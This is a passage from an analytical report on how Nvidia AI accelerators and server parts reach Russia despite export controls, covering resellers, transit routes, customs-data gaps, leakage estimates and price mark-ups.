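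None of these posts proves that a server arrived. A reseller can advertise stock it doesn't own and look for a supplier once a customer pays, and several resellers can advertise the same machines. The photographs Runli Tech posts show that somebody had the hardware, but it may not have been Runli Tech.

There is less evidence of delivery, and it is more general. WireScreen checked Runli Tech against trade data from the website 52WMB and found that it had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. This does not establish that any shipment contained an H100, H200 or B300, and the 80 servers are known only as an offer.

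The advertisements are more informative as a guide to what Russian buyers can ask for. Shreya was shipping H100s about two years after Nvidia released them. In 2026, resellers were offering Russians the current generation of chips. Either chips are reaching the Russian market sooner after release, or sellers have become more willing to promise the newest ones.

On 16 November 2026, BIS introduced licence requirements for semiconductor shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, after reports that companies in Malaysia and Singapore had been supplying China. Three days later, Runli Tech told its Russian readers that having chips in stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed a legal re-export, and that sending them by that route did not remove American controls. The second point was already true before the new rule, because B300s needed a US licence to go to Hong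 Kong, which American export law treats as part of China. The new rule added a check on the sale into Malaysia, before the chips reached Hong Kong.

The post is a rare case of a seller explaining a new American rule to the people the rule is meant to stop. But one post does not show that supplies fell, and the seller could have been preparing customers for a higher price.

### Parts for Russian-built servers

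Russian companies also assemble their own servers from imported parts. The state prefers to buy these, since officials and state-owned firms are under pressure to replace foreign brands with machines on a register of domestic products. *Sovereign cyberpunk*, an investigation by The Insider, a Russian outlet that works from abroad, traced the parts and found that the "Russian" servers run on Intel and AMD processors. TSMC had been due to make Russia's own Elbrus and Baikal processors but rejected the contracts because of sanctions.

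The Insider's investigation covers ordinary processors, motherboards and storage drives, and its figures do not include AI chips. It is still relevant to them because an accelerator is useless without the rest of the computer. The article singles out the Xeon Platinum 8458P, which is from the generation of Intel processors that TechSpot lists for Shreya's Dell servers. A Russian company that can get such processors and suitable motherboards can import accelerators as loose cards, which are easier to carry and to describe vaguely than a finished server.

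In 2024 Russia imported $13 million worth of processors made by Intel, AMD and Altera, then an Intel subsidiary. The main exporters were three shell companies in Hong Kong. Exora, a Thai firm, advertised itself as a high-volume wholesaler of Intel and AMD products, although Intel does not list it as a distributor in Thailand. Kominvex, in Serbia, supplied Xeon models that have no real use outside servers. Russia imported more motherboards by value, $21 million, and the leading exporters were also shell companies.

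Some of the sellers were regular suppliers. Russia bought about 35,000 imported servers in 2024, and the leading supplier was Telperien, a Slovak company. Two Serbian firms, Avala Informatika and Soha Info, sent Russia more than $160 million worth of electronic components in 2023 and 2024. Russian customs data suggest that the storage drives they sold were shipped from Taiwan and Hong Kong without passing through Serbia. The Insider obtained documents showing that Adata, the Taiwanese maker of those drives, had signed supply agreements directly with both firms.

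The Russian companies named on the forms are mostly medium-sized resellers. The Insider argues that the goods then move to a handful of large systems integrators, which design and install computing for big customers. The best known is Yadro, which makes servers and supplies the equipment Russia uses to filter internet traffic. OCS distributes Yadro's machines, T1 builds data centres for defence companies, and Fplus makes servers and develops AI hardware. Government bodies and state-owned firms account for almost half of the server market, and government affiliates ordered more than half of the data centres built in 2024.

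The evidence for the final step is circumstantial, and The Insider acknowledges that tracing each part from customs to the finished server is virtually impossible. It reasons instead that few Russian companies build servers that need a $5,300 processor, so the processors probably go to those companies. The evidence is stronger for parts made for one company's products. Between January and July 2024, Russia imported $14 million worth of Taiwanese cases, circuits and other components made for Yadro's servers, which are of little use to anyone else. Inferring the buyer from who could use the goods would also work well for H100s bought by the hundreds, which few Russian companies can house and power, but poorly for single cards, which any university or software firm could use.

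### The transit countries in 2026

China and Hong Kong are the main route for chips into Russia. WireScreen cites an estimate that China provided 88% of Russia's advanced chips by value. Dozens of Chinese vendors list H100s, H200s and newer Nvidia chips on AliExpress, Alibaba's retail site. The sellers are typically companies registered in China with stock in Hong Kong or elsewhere abroad. Hong Kong's government enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries, and the UN has imposed none on Russia over the invasion. This route is weaker for AI chips than for washing-machine chips because China is itself under American controls. An AI chip in Hong Kong has often been smuggled once already, and Russian buyers compete for it with Chinese buyers who are many times richer. Gamers Nexus's account of Chinese intermediaries running short in November 2026 is consistent with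 this.

In 2024, The Decoder ranked India as the second-biggest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, behind China. Unlike China, India had lawful access to the newest AI chips. Reports of Yle's findings single out other countries, but not India. The sanctions on Shreya may have frightened off other Indian exporters, or the customs data Yle used may just be incomplete for India. The BIS rule of November 2026 does not add India to the countries that need a licence.

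No Malaysian company appears as a seller to Russia in any of these cases. The servers are made or stocked in Malaysia, then pass to Indian or Chinese sellers before reaching Russia. Singapore, a regional base for many chip buyers, has drawn more attention over chips going to China than over chips going to Russia.

Türkiye and the UAE are both on Yle's map, but few details are available. The Finnlife cargo shows that Nvidia equipment went to Russia from Türkiye at least once. Like India, Türkiye belonged to Country Group A:5 in 2024, so American suppliers could send it AI chips without a licence. US pressure has led Türkiye to tighten customs controls on goods bound for Russia, but the EU's sanctions package of April 2026 still added Turkish and Emirati companies to its list. The UAE is also one of the world's most ambitious legitimate buyers of AI chips. American licences for its data centres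 come with security conditions, but a small trading firm in Dubai that sells a few servers to Russia is much less visible than those data centres.

Central Asia was a common route for electronics going to Russia in 2022 and 2023, and the EU's measures against Kyrgyzstan show that European governments still worry about it. Yet none of the AI chip sellers that these investigations name is Central Asian. Few chips may take this route, because Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan have few distributors of data-centre hardware and a big order from there would look strange to Dell, unlike one from India. Or the investigations may have missed the trade. Both countries share a customs union with Russia, so goods that have cleared customs in Almaty can go on to Russia by road without another customs declaration for journalists to find.

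### What the routes share

Single-use sellers are the most conspicuous feature of Yle's data, but they probably don't account for most of the value. Shreya sold for two years, Telperien and the two Serbian companies sold for at least a year or two, and each of them outsold dozens of small shells. The buyers seem to change less often than the sellers. Main Chain used two Indian suppliers, Mayak got Nvidia goods through two Finnish firms, and The Insider found that six of about 150 Russian importers of storage devices took more than half of the shipments. A list of suspicious buyers would therefore stay useful longer than a list of suspicious sellers. But it would help only if sellers checked it and acted on it, and sellers in Mumbai or Foshan have no legal or financial reason to.

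The first sale usually seems to have been lawful. Nobody has shown that Dell or Nvidia knew where Shreya's servers were going, and in 2024 a sale to Malaysia or India needed no special permission. But it may be too generous to call some makers honest. Adata had contracts with the companies that exported its drives to Russia, so a basic check of their trade records, which are for sale, would have alerted it. Whether a similar check would have worked in Shreya's case depends on how many sales separated Dell from the exporter. With one sale in between, checking the customer's customer might have been enough, but with three, Dell would have needed a way to track the servers themselves.

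In most of the cases, the decisive sale took place where American and European investigators cannot search offices or arrest directors. The exception is Finland, where Luminor's chief executive faces charges because he did business within reach of Finnish prosecutors. The shell companies in Hong Kong risk little more than a sanctions listing. But the goods often passed through allied or friendly territory. Some of the Serbian firms' drives were shipped from Taiwan, which has its own export controls on Russia, and the Finnlife shipment left Türkiye, a NATO member, with a Finnish agent named on the papers. The seller, the agent and the cargo can each be in a different country, so customs officers in any one of them see only their own part of the deal.

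## How many chips get through, and how far the counts can be trusted

A leakage rate is the share of controlled goods that reaches a barred buyer, and people who quote one often leave out what it is a share of. For Russia and AI chips, there are three obvious choices:

- The share of world output: of all the AI chips that factories make in a year, how many end up in Russia.
- The share of pre-war imports: how much Russia buys now compared with what it bought before February 2022.
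- The share of demand met: of the chips that Russian companies would buy if the trade were legal, how many they get.

The share of world chip output that reaches Russia is useful for adding up the world's computing power, but judging whether sanctions hold Russia back requires the share of Russian demand that is met. The share of demand met is the hardest to measure, because nobody records the purchases companies would have made without sanctions. Most published estimates use the share of pre-war imports, which is a rough substitute.

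### One trader's shipments

The best-documented case is Shreya, the Mumbai drug distributor. The 998 servers with confirmed H100s that it sent to Russia between April and August 2024 held eight chips each:

998 × 8 = 7,984 chips

The 113 servers without known specifications could raise the total to 8,888 at most.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, publishes quarterly estimates of how many chips Nvidia shipped. For 2024, its *AI chip production* gives about 551,000, 649,000, 791,000 and 681,000 H100s and H200s, which it counts together, for a total of 2.67 million. Shreya's chips were therefore 0.3% of the year's output, or one in about 335, and about 0.7% of what Nvidia shipped in the same five months.

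Epoch AI cannot see Nvidia's order book, so it estimates sales from the revenue that Nvidia reports from AI computing. It divides that revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides by an estimated average price. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s up to October 2025, while Huang has said 4 million. Both figures exclude China. An error of that size hardly changes the 0.3%. But the gap is about 300,000 chips, nearly forty times what Shreya sent, so a leak on the scale of Shreya's would not show up in any global count.

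Shreya's chips were 0.3% of the H100s and H200s shipped worldwide in 2024, but this one trader could have met more than half of Russian demand. Russia has about 2% of the world economy. If, without sanctions, its companies had bought 2% of those chips, or about 53,000, Shreya's would have met about 15% of the year's demand. The real share was probably higher, because a handful of American cloud companies bought a large part of the world's H100s and Russia has nothing like them. If Russian companies had wanted only 0.5% of the chips, or about 13,400, Shreya alone would have met 60%. These percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows what Russian companies would have bought.

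Russia's H100 imports cannot be expressed as a share of pre-war imports, because the pre-war figure is zero. Nvidia began shipping H100s in the second half of 2022, after the ban. Analysts who want a before-and-after comparison have to use broader categories, such as all integrated circuits.

Leakage can also be very high on one route even when it is tiny worldwide. According to TechSpot, suppliers in Malaysia shipped 1,407 servers of Shreya's model to India between March and August 2024. If the 834 or more servers that reached Russia with papers listing Malaysia were part of the same flow, at least 59% of the servers on that route were diverted there. An investigator checking Indian orders for this model would then have had a better than even chance of finding a diverted server.

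### Why Yle's total is smaller than Bloomberg's

Yle's total for all routes since February 2022, about $108 million, is little more than a third of the total Bloomberg found for Shreya's route alone. Both used customs records, and Shreya shipped its servers within the period Yle covers, so Yle's total cannot include them at full value.

One possible reason is that a server contains much more than Nvidia's chips. But Huang's figures imply an average price of about $25,000 for an H100 or H200. At that price, 7,984 of them would be worth about $200 million, still nearly double Yle's total for almost five years.

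Official trade statistics suggest that Bloomberg's figure is not too high. Risinger and colleagues track Tier 3.A of the high priority list, which covers electronics outside the top two tiers and so should include servers. Russia's imports of these goods from India averaged $1 million to $10 million a month in 2023. They reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September, after a US warning to Indian banks. Imports in June and August alone totaled $206 million. The surge is about the right size for Shreya's servers and came at the right time, though the statistics and Bloomberg's records may both come from the same Indian export declarations.

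Missing Russian records could explain part of the gap. Since late 2024, Russian customs data have contained no entries for many kinds of electronics, which would lower any count for 2025 and 2026. Shreya's shipments ended before then, but Risinger and colleagues note that the shipment-level Russian records available through unofficial channels have been incomplete since 2023. Yle's data may therefore have been missing some or all of Shreya's deliveries.

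The most likely explanation is that the records listed Shreya's shipments under Dell's name, since they were Dell PowerEdge servers. A search for Nvidia goods would find loose graphics cards, Jetson modules and servers sold under Nvidia's own name, but it could easily miss a Dell machine with Nvidia chips inside. RBC-Ukraine and nra.lv describe the goods Yle counted as Nvidia products, and TechSpot reports the Shreya servers as a separate case. This is an inference, because some of the records Bloomberg used may have named the H100s, in which case a text search for the chip would have found them.

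If the two counts do not overlap, they add up to about $400 million, which is a better minimum than either figure alone. The true total could be higher, because neither count would include a server from another maker sold by a trader no journalist has looked at.

### Imports by Russia's records and by its partners'

The most widely repeated figure for Russia's electronics imports is also one of the oldest. In December 2022, Reuters and the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported that Russia had imported at least $2.6 billion worth of computer and other electronic components in the seven months from April to October that year. The Moscow Times' *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* (2022) carried the finding on 14 December. The newspaper's site also has the article at a URL dated November 2025, so the figure is easy to mistake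 for a recent one.

That is about $370 million a month for components of every kind. At least $777 million of the total was for products of Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Infineon, whose chips had turned up in Russian weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022). Importers adapted quickly. According to Cyprus Mail's *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022), a St Petersburg company that a Russian businessman had set up only that April had already imported $138 million worth of electronics. AI chips can only have been a small part of this, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped fewer than 40,000 H100s worldwide in 2022.

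The Moscow Times reported that the US Commerce Department thought Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70% since the invasion. But Russian customs records that Reuters bought from three commercial providers showed that the declared value of semiconductor imports had "risen sharply".

In *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, the trade-control analysts Kossek and Stewart (2024) later found the same contradiction and traced it to the choice of records. They followed the four Tier 1 codes, which cover integrated circuits, in two sources. One was United Nations mirror data, meaning a country's imports as its trading partners report them. Before 2022, partners reported selling Russia $80 million to $100 million worth of these chips in a typical month. In 2022 and 2023 the monthly figure was between a half and two-thirds lower, close to the Commerce Department's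 estimate, which may rest on the same kind of data.

The other source was Russian customs records. They usually showed imports of $50 million to $150 million a month in 2020 and 2021. Imports reached almost $300 million in December 2022, levelled off at about $200 million a month in early to mid-2023, and came close to $300 million again that December. The two sources had roughly agreed before the war, but by 2023 Russian customs officers were recording at least four times as much as exporters reported.

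The Russian records for 2023 are probably closer to the truth, because Russian importers had little to hide, while a trader in Hong Kong risked American sanctions by naming Russia as the destination. But these figures are in dollars. Kossek and Stewart found that the net weight of the same imports had fallen slightly from pre-war levels, so Russia was paying more for slightly less.

For the same four product codes, Russia's imports are a third to a half of their pre-war level according to exporters, well over 100% according to Russian customs values, and slightly under 100% by weight. People can therefore cite accurate figures to argue either that chip sanctions work or that they fail.

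The country named in a customs record can make trade appear to have moved when the sellers are still in the same place. Kossek and Stewart found that in some datasets, imports from Hong Kong dropped sharply in March 2023 and were replaced by imports from Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam, Thailand and the United States. But when they sorted the records by the seller's location, Hong Kong companies still supplied nearly all of these goods.

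The KSE Institute's own estimates differ in much the same way. An earlier study, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, put imports of battlefield goods only 10% below pre-sanctions levels, and imports of other components nearly 29% below. In the 2026 tracker, Risinger and colleagues find that imports of the 50 high priority codes have fallen by more than half in value for an extended period, and probably by more in volume. Russia's trade may have shrunk between the two studies, but their sources also differ. The earlier study covered 2023, when researchers could still get fairly complete Russian records, while the tracker relies on what other countries report. Risinger and colleagues write that their method "systematically undercounts" evasion of the controls, so the fall of more than half is best read as the largest plausible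 cut.

None of these figures is for AI chips alone. Chinese-made chips were still less than 10% of Russia's Tier 1 imports in Kossek and Stewart's data, so Russia was mostly buying the Western brands that the controls cover.

### Records that disappeared

Much of the Russian data became unusable in 2025. The Insider's *Covering their trail* (2025) found that about 180 categories of goods under EU or US restrictions had disappeared from Russia's customs database, including computer equipment, routers, integrated circuits, navigation devices and chipmaking machines. The last entries for these goods date from the end of 2024, and the database shows zero imports of them for 2025.

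The Insider concluded that officials were deliberately leaving these shipments out of the customs data, probably to protect suppliers from new sanctions. It looked at companies that had imported almost nothing but microchips. If they had begun to declare the chips as something else, their total imports should have stayed about the same. Instead the companies disappeared from the customs data. Tax records gave no sign that they were closing or losing much business, as would be expected if they had really stopped importing chips. The Insider put Russia's imports of sanctioned goods at more than $5.7 billion in the first three months of 2025, a slightly faster pace than the $22 billion of 2024.

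Some Russian figures were unreliable even before that. Official customs data for 2024 show imports of Intel processors down 95% from the year before and AMD processors down 81%, according to TechSpot (2025), citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Combined imports of the two brands fell from 537,000 processors to 37,000. Yet Rikor, a Russian computer maker, told Kommersant that it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than in 2023 and over three times the customs total for both brands nationwide.

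Rikor has an interest in looking well supplied, and it may have been counting other brands too. But other manufacturers also told Kommersant that deliveries were growing, and one executive said delivery sheets often omit the word "processor". The Insider traced the parts of Russian-built servers and counted $13 million worth of processors for 2024, which is probably far too low for the same reason.

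A processor mislabelled as a "component" still counts towards Russia's total imports, and a patient researcher might find it by looking at who bought it. Deletion removes correctly labelled records entirely, so an H100 server that arrived in 2025 under its correct code would be missing from the Russian database.

Counts from Russian records for 2025 and 2026 are therefore much less reliable than earlier ones, and a falling total is little evidence that fewer chips are getting through. If Yle's data came from the Russian side, most of its €100 million probably dates from before 2025. The resellers that WireScreen followed were still advertising Nvidia servers in October 2026. TechSpot reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered a Jetson module from a Russian cruise missile and dated the part to March 2025, so at least some Nvidia hardware has reached Russia since the records went blank.

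### What mirror data can and cannot repair

The great advantage of mirror data is that they come from the customs records of Russia's trading partners, so officials in Moscow cannot delete them. That is why Risinger and colleagues could see the surge in exports from India in 2024. The Chinese customs service still publishes monthly figures for exports to Russia, and China supplies about three-quarters of the high priority goods that countries report sending there.

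The trade data Risinger and colleagues use has gaps for countries that matter much more for smuggled electronics than for trade in general. The countries whose data they can use account for some 97–98% of all Russian imports, but that percentage includes food, cars and clothing. The UAE publishes no product-level figures, although an earlier KSE study found that about 5% of Russia's high priority imports came from there in 2023. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Thailand's stop in February 2025, its highest month on record, at $32 million.

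Countries that do report their exports to Russia may understate them. Governments under Western pressure to cut this trade would rather not publish large figures for it, and traders can name a neighbouring country as the destination. Risinger and colleagues compared mirror data with shipment-level customs records and found that the mirror data fell short by more than shipping costs could explain. China, the largest supplier, and Hong Kong were among the main sources of the gap.

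Mirror data also don't show where goods go after they reach a trading hub. If an American firm sells processors to Hong Kong and a dealer there resells some of them to Russia, the American figures show only the sale to Hong Kong. Risinger and colleagues consider it unrealistic to detect such resales by comparing what Hong Kong, the UAE or Türkiye imports with what it plausibly needs, because legitimate trade through these places is so large. Russia's share of the high priority goods that the sanctioning countries export was almost negligible even before 2022, so a leak to Russia is hard to see in general trade figures, just as a leak that is a small share of world output is hard to see in Epoch AI's chip counts.

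The customs codes are also too broad to identify AI servers, because 8471.50 covers an office computer's processing unit as well as a server with eight H100s. The Indian figures for August 2024 prove that something expensive was going to Russia, but only Bloomberg's shipment records, which list a model name and seller for each delivery, established that it was AI servers.

Shipment records from the exporting countries are probably the best remaining source, since they are just as detailed and don't depend on Moscow. But commercial firms sell these records for only some countries, and a chip seller who expects journalists to read them can describe the goods more vaguely.

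### How many chips Russia may have

The Russian analyst firm TAdviser estimated the country's 2025 market in AI accelerators at 62.7 billion roubles, or about $750 million at that year's exchange rate. This offers a check that does not depend on customs data alone. Russian import records showed no imports of computer equipment or integrated circuits that year, so TAdviser must have used sources other than those records.

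A market total gives an idea of scale, but it doesn't show how much of Russian demand is met, because it counts only what companies bought. Shreya's $300 million in five months is equivalent to $720 million a year, close to TAdviser's figure. The match may be a coincidence, because exports from India had collapsed by September 2024 and other suppliers would have had to replace them to keep up that rate. But if TAdviser is even roughly right, Russian companies spent several times as much on accelerators in one year as Yle could find in nearly five.

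At the average price of Shreya's servers, about $260,000 each, $750 million would buy about 2,900 servers with about 23,000 H100s. This is only an estimate of what the money could have bought. Some of it may have gone on cheaper graphics cards, Chinese accelerators or middlemen's markups, and buyers of the newer B300 would have got fewer but faster chips.

The evidence therefore supports a minimum of about 8,000 H100-equivalents for Russia's stock, which is the total of Shreya's confirmed deliveries. Russia must have more than that, because Yle found hundreds of other sellers and Russian companies could legally buy Nvidia's older A100s before 2022, but nobody has published a count that would allow a reliable maximum.

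Global AI computing capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Shreya's chips are about 0.05% of that, and even a generous guess of 23,000 H100s would be about 0.15%. To hold 1% of the total, Russia would need 150,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nineteen times the confirmed number.

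## What Russia pays, and what prices reveal

Prices are better evidence than chip counts of how hard the chips were to get. Traders compete for Russian customers. If it is easy to send a server from Mumbai to Moscow, a trader who asks double will lose the order to one who asks 10% more, and the Russian price will exceed the price elsewhere by roughly the cost of an extra middleman. If banks refuse the payments and suppliers stop answering, fewer traders will take the order, and those who do will charge for the risk. A wide and lasting price gap is therefore a sign that controls work at least as a tax, although smugglers collect the money.

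The inference has two weak points. First, low demand also keeps prices down, so a small gap would be consistent with Kiselev's view that Russia could not do much with the chips, as well as with the critics' view that it can always get them. Second, price data cover only completed sales, so they would miss a Russian company that wanted ten thousand H100s in one delivery and found no seller.

### Measuring the mark-up

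The mark-up is how much more a sanctioned buyer pays than others pay for the same good:

mark-up = (price Russia pays ÷ price others pay) − 1

A mark-up of 100% means double the price. Customs records rarely give a price, so economists divide the declared value of a shipment by the number of items, or by its weight if nobody counted the items. The result, called a unit value, can rise for reasons unrelated to controls.

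Prices may have risen worldwide. A weaker rouble makes every import more expensive in roubles, so most studies compare dollar prices. Invoices can also be inaccurate. A Russian importer who wants to move money abroad may ask a friendly supplier to overstate the price, and one who wants to pay less import tax may ask the supplier to understate it.

Changes in quality are the hardest to remove. In the Russian customs figures that Kossek and Stewart analysed, the value of the most critical chips rose while their weight fell slightly, which suggests that the price per kilogram roughly doubled. But an H100 costs far more per gram than the controller in a washing machine, so a shift towards server hardware would have raised the price per kilogram even if sellers had not raised their prices.

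A better method is to compare how much a good's price rose for Russia with how much it rose for the same seller's other customers:

extra rise = (1 + rise for Russia) ÷ (1 + rise for others) − 1

This removes the effect of world price rises and of any lasting difference in quality between what Russia buys and what others buy, but it can't remove the effect of a change in quality after the invasion.

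### What sanctioned goods cost

Economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies have used this method since early in the war. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola 2023) compared export prices for battlefield and other dual-use goods in the first half of 2021 with those in the first half of 2023. It covered goods for which China and Türkiye report quantities, 34 product lines for China and 82 for Türkiye. A later study from the same institute extended the Chinese comparison to 2024. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the reported price rises. The results are approximate because most of these rises are medians.

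| Seller and period | Price rise for Russia | Price rise for others | Extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2021 to 2023 | 78% | 12% | 59% |
| China, 2021 to 2024 | 87% | 9% | 72% |
| Türkiye, 2021 to 2023 | 80% | 19% | 51% |
| Türkiye, only goods that started at similar prices | 79% | 26% | 42% |

Press reports differ on what the 9% measures. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) describes it as the rise in what Russia paid for sanctioned goods from countries other than China. The Moscow Times (2025) describes it as the rise in the price of similar Chinese goods shipped to other countries. The table uses the second reading because it matches the design of Simola's earlier study.

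Dollar totals can mislead because higher prices can hide a drop in supply. Ma reports that the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell 13%, so the average price roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.02).

In a review of later research, *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, Simola (2026) reports that prices of sanctioned goods from China rose by an extra 40–60% compared with other products, and that prices from Central Asia doubled. But Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that some countries also charged Russia more for unsanctioned goods. Part of the mark-up therefore seems to come from the war, payment trouble and the departure of Western competitors, and lifting the ban on one product would not remove that part.

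Estimated price rises are much smaller when economists follow individual firms. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) uses confidential monthly Turkish customs data, broken down by exporter, product and destination, to compare each firm's sales to Russia with its sales to the rest of the world. For sanctioned goods, the value of exports to Russia rose 4.6 log points more than the quantity, which implies a price rise of about 5%. Simola's figure for Türkiye is ten times larger. The two are not strictly comparable, because the Corsetti paper excludes goods that Türkiye merely re-exported and covers a wider range of products. Still, the difference suggests that much of the rise in unit values came from new sellers and different goods rather than from established firms charging existing customers more.

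Russian buyers also bear financing costs that unit values don't capture. Among Turkish firms that had exported to Russia before the war, the share of sales paid in advance rose by 6.4 percentage points. A Russian company that pays three months early and borrows at 16% a year pays about 4% of the price in interest.

Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief from the French research centre CEPII, tried to find out where the extra money goes. They compared what Russia and other countries paid for the same product from the same country up to June 2024. For the common high priority items, bought from countries without sanctions, prices at the Russian border were 122% higher than the pre-war pattern would predict. That breaks into two parts:

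1.45 × 1.54 ≈ 2.2

The 1.45 is the rise in the price at which the goods left the exporting country, and Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute such rises mainly to higher profit margins. The 1.54 is the widening of the gap between that price and the one Russian customs recorded, which they treat as freight and insurance. The increase seems too large to be freight and insurance alone, since bearings and chips cost little to ship relative to their value. The gap is calculated from two customs declarations, so it would also widen if exporters understated the price or importers overstated it.

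They also found that goods a third country had bought from the West and re-exported to Russia rose in price by only about 5%, against 27% for other goods. An AI server shipped from Mumbai is this kind of re-export. For high-priority items alone, the estimated rise for re-exports was 58%, but the margin of error is too wide to conclude much from it.

The study closest to the AI chip trade is *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), which used Russian records of individual shipments from 2016 to 2023. The records list trademarks, so the study could track Western brands wherever the goods were made or sold. Prices of Western-branded goods rose about 20–25% more than prices of the same products under Chinese or other neutral brands. The gap opened in spring 2022, widened for about a year and then held steady. It was larger for brands whose owners had taken a harder line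 on leaving Russia, as Dell and Nvidia both did. Many new importers entered the trade, so it is unlikely that a few dominant firms were overcharging their customers.

Some of the trade through Central Asia leaves no Russian price to study. *Lost in transit, and other ways of working around trade sanctions* and *The Eurasian Roundabout*, both by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, describe how some goods documented as exports to a neighbour of Russia, such as Kazakhstan, travel through Russia and never reach their official destination. The documents would show a sale to a Kazakh buyer, and the price the Russian customer paid would not be recorded anywhere.

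### Three hundred percent or fifty

The KSE Institute's tracker gives two mark-ups for a list of 50 goods. In 2025, according to Risinger and colleagues, Russia paid China roughly four times as much for these goods as China's other customers did, a mark-up of about 300%. But compared with the world price, the mark-up on all Russia's purchases of them was below 50% for most of the war, and it seems to have shrunk in recent months.

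A high and a low estimate of Russia's mark-up can both be true if they use different baselines. Suppose China sells a component to most customers for $10, a better version made elsewhere costs $50, and the world average is $30. If Russia pays China $40, the mark-up is 300% over what China's other customers pay and 33% over the world average. Part of the larger mark-up may also be because Russia buys China's better versions. Russia already paid a premium on Chinese goods in 2021, when hardly any of them were under sanctions.

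Russia pays the highest mark-ups on goods other than chips. The Chinese premium on computer-controlled machine tools rose from a modest level before the invasion to nearly 300% in 2025, because Russia had bought almost all of its machines from the West and had no alternative to Chinese suppliers. The Chinese premium was lowest in the two tiers that cover integrated circuits and communications equipment. For other electronics, the group that should include servers, Russia paid only slightly more than the world price.

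This finding may not hold for AI hardware, because the tracker's method is poorly suited to it. Risinger and colleagues weight each price by the number of items, so a $260,000 server counts as much as one cheap transistor. They also cap very high prices to keep errors from distorting the average, and the cap would probably apply to a machine with eight H100s, which is filed under the same code as an office computer. The low Chinese premium on integrated circuits leaves out most Western processors, because they reach Russia from Hong Kong, which the tracker counts separately. In the tracker's first edition, Risinger and colleagues thought Hong Kong traders were probably re-exporting some of these processors at a mark-up, but gave no figure.

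Simola cites Russian surveys in which firms often rated the substitutes, especially Chinese ones, as worse than what they had used before. TechSpot cites a 2022 report that 40% of the chips Russia bought on China's grey market were defective. If a buyer has to throw away four chips in ten, each working chip costs 67% more than the invoice price, an increase that trade statistics would not show.

### The price of one AI server

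Shreya's shipments of Dell servers from India in 2024 allow a more direct test. The reported average price was $260,000 per server, so the 1,111 servers come to $289 million, which rounds to the $300 million total.

What would a legal buyer have paid? At the average of about $25,000 per chip that Huang's figures imply, the eight H100s alone would cost $200,000. A server cannot normally sell for less than the chips inside it, so the mark-up was at most about 30%:

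260,000 ÷ 200,000 − 1 = 30%

The real mark-up was almost certainly lower, because a legal buyer also pays for two server processors, memory, storage, network cards, the case and Dell's profit. If these came to $40,000, the legal price was $240,000 and the mark-up was 8%. If they came to $60,000, there was no mark-up. The $25,000 average includes Nvidia's largest customers, who presumably get discounts, so an ordinary company would have paid more for the same machine and the mark-up would be smaller still.

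A gap this small counts against the enforcement view. It is about what an extra middleman would charge in a low-risk trade, and far below the doubling of prices that would halve what a Russian company could buy. Much of the explanation is that the trade was legal in India and nobody had punished Shreya for it until the autumn of 2024. Emlinger and Lefebvre list India among the countries whose exporters raised their prices to Russia the most, but Shreya apparently did not need to charge much extra, or chose not to.

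The declared value covers only the sale from Shreya to the Russian trading companies that received the servers. If those companies added 25% on resale, the final customer paid $325,000, or 35% above a legal price of $240,000. Part of the payment could also have gone through another company and never appeared on the form. The Russian customer also lacked the warranty a legal buyer would normally get, since Dell had closed its Russian business two years earlier and would not repair a failed server or replace a failed H100.

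These sales also took place before the Indian route almost completely closed in September 2024. Later buyers had to find other sellers, probably at higher prices.

### Competing with Chinese buyers

Most of those other sellers are in China and Hong Kong, where a sought-after chip already costs more than it does in countries with legal access. Sellers there add a second mark-up for Russian buyers. If the first mark-up is 20% and the second is 25%, a Russian buyer pays 50% more than the legal price (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5).

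The Chinese mark-up may be fairly low. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and institutes cost about $30,400 each, a fifth more than the $25,000 average. The comparison is rough because the 56 chips may not all be H100s or H200s, and a handful of chips costs more per chip than an order of thousands.

The trade is also fairly open. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) followed it through Hong Kong and Shenzhen and found middlemen, university users and repair shops willing to talk on camera. Open trade among many sellers usually keeps margins thin, but some of the goods have no legal equivalent to compare prices with. Repair shops rebuild banned graphics cards with more memory than Nvidia sold them with, and one buyer in the United States strips video cards and ships only the processors to China. The price of a rebuilt card covers the technician's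 work as well as the smuggler's risk.

If Russian prices follow Chinese ones, controls aimed at China also raise prices in Russia. American licences for H200 sales to China should then ease the shortage there and make the chips cheaper in Russia too, even though the US still refuses every sale to Russia.

### Rental prices

Russian clouds such as Yandex Cloud, Cloud.ru and Selectel rent out GPUs by the hour, and their rates offer another way to look for a mark-up, since a cloud has to recover what it paid for the chip. At Shreya's price, each H100 cost $32,500, including its share of the server. If the cloud rents it out 70% of the time for four years, or about 24,500 hours, the hardware costs $1.33 for each hour sold. A 30% mark-up on the server would raise that to $1.72. Electricity adds only about seven cents an hour for an H100 at full power, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

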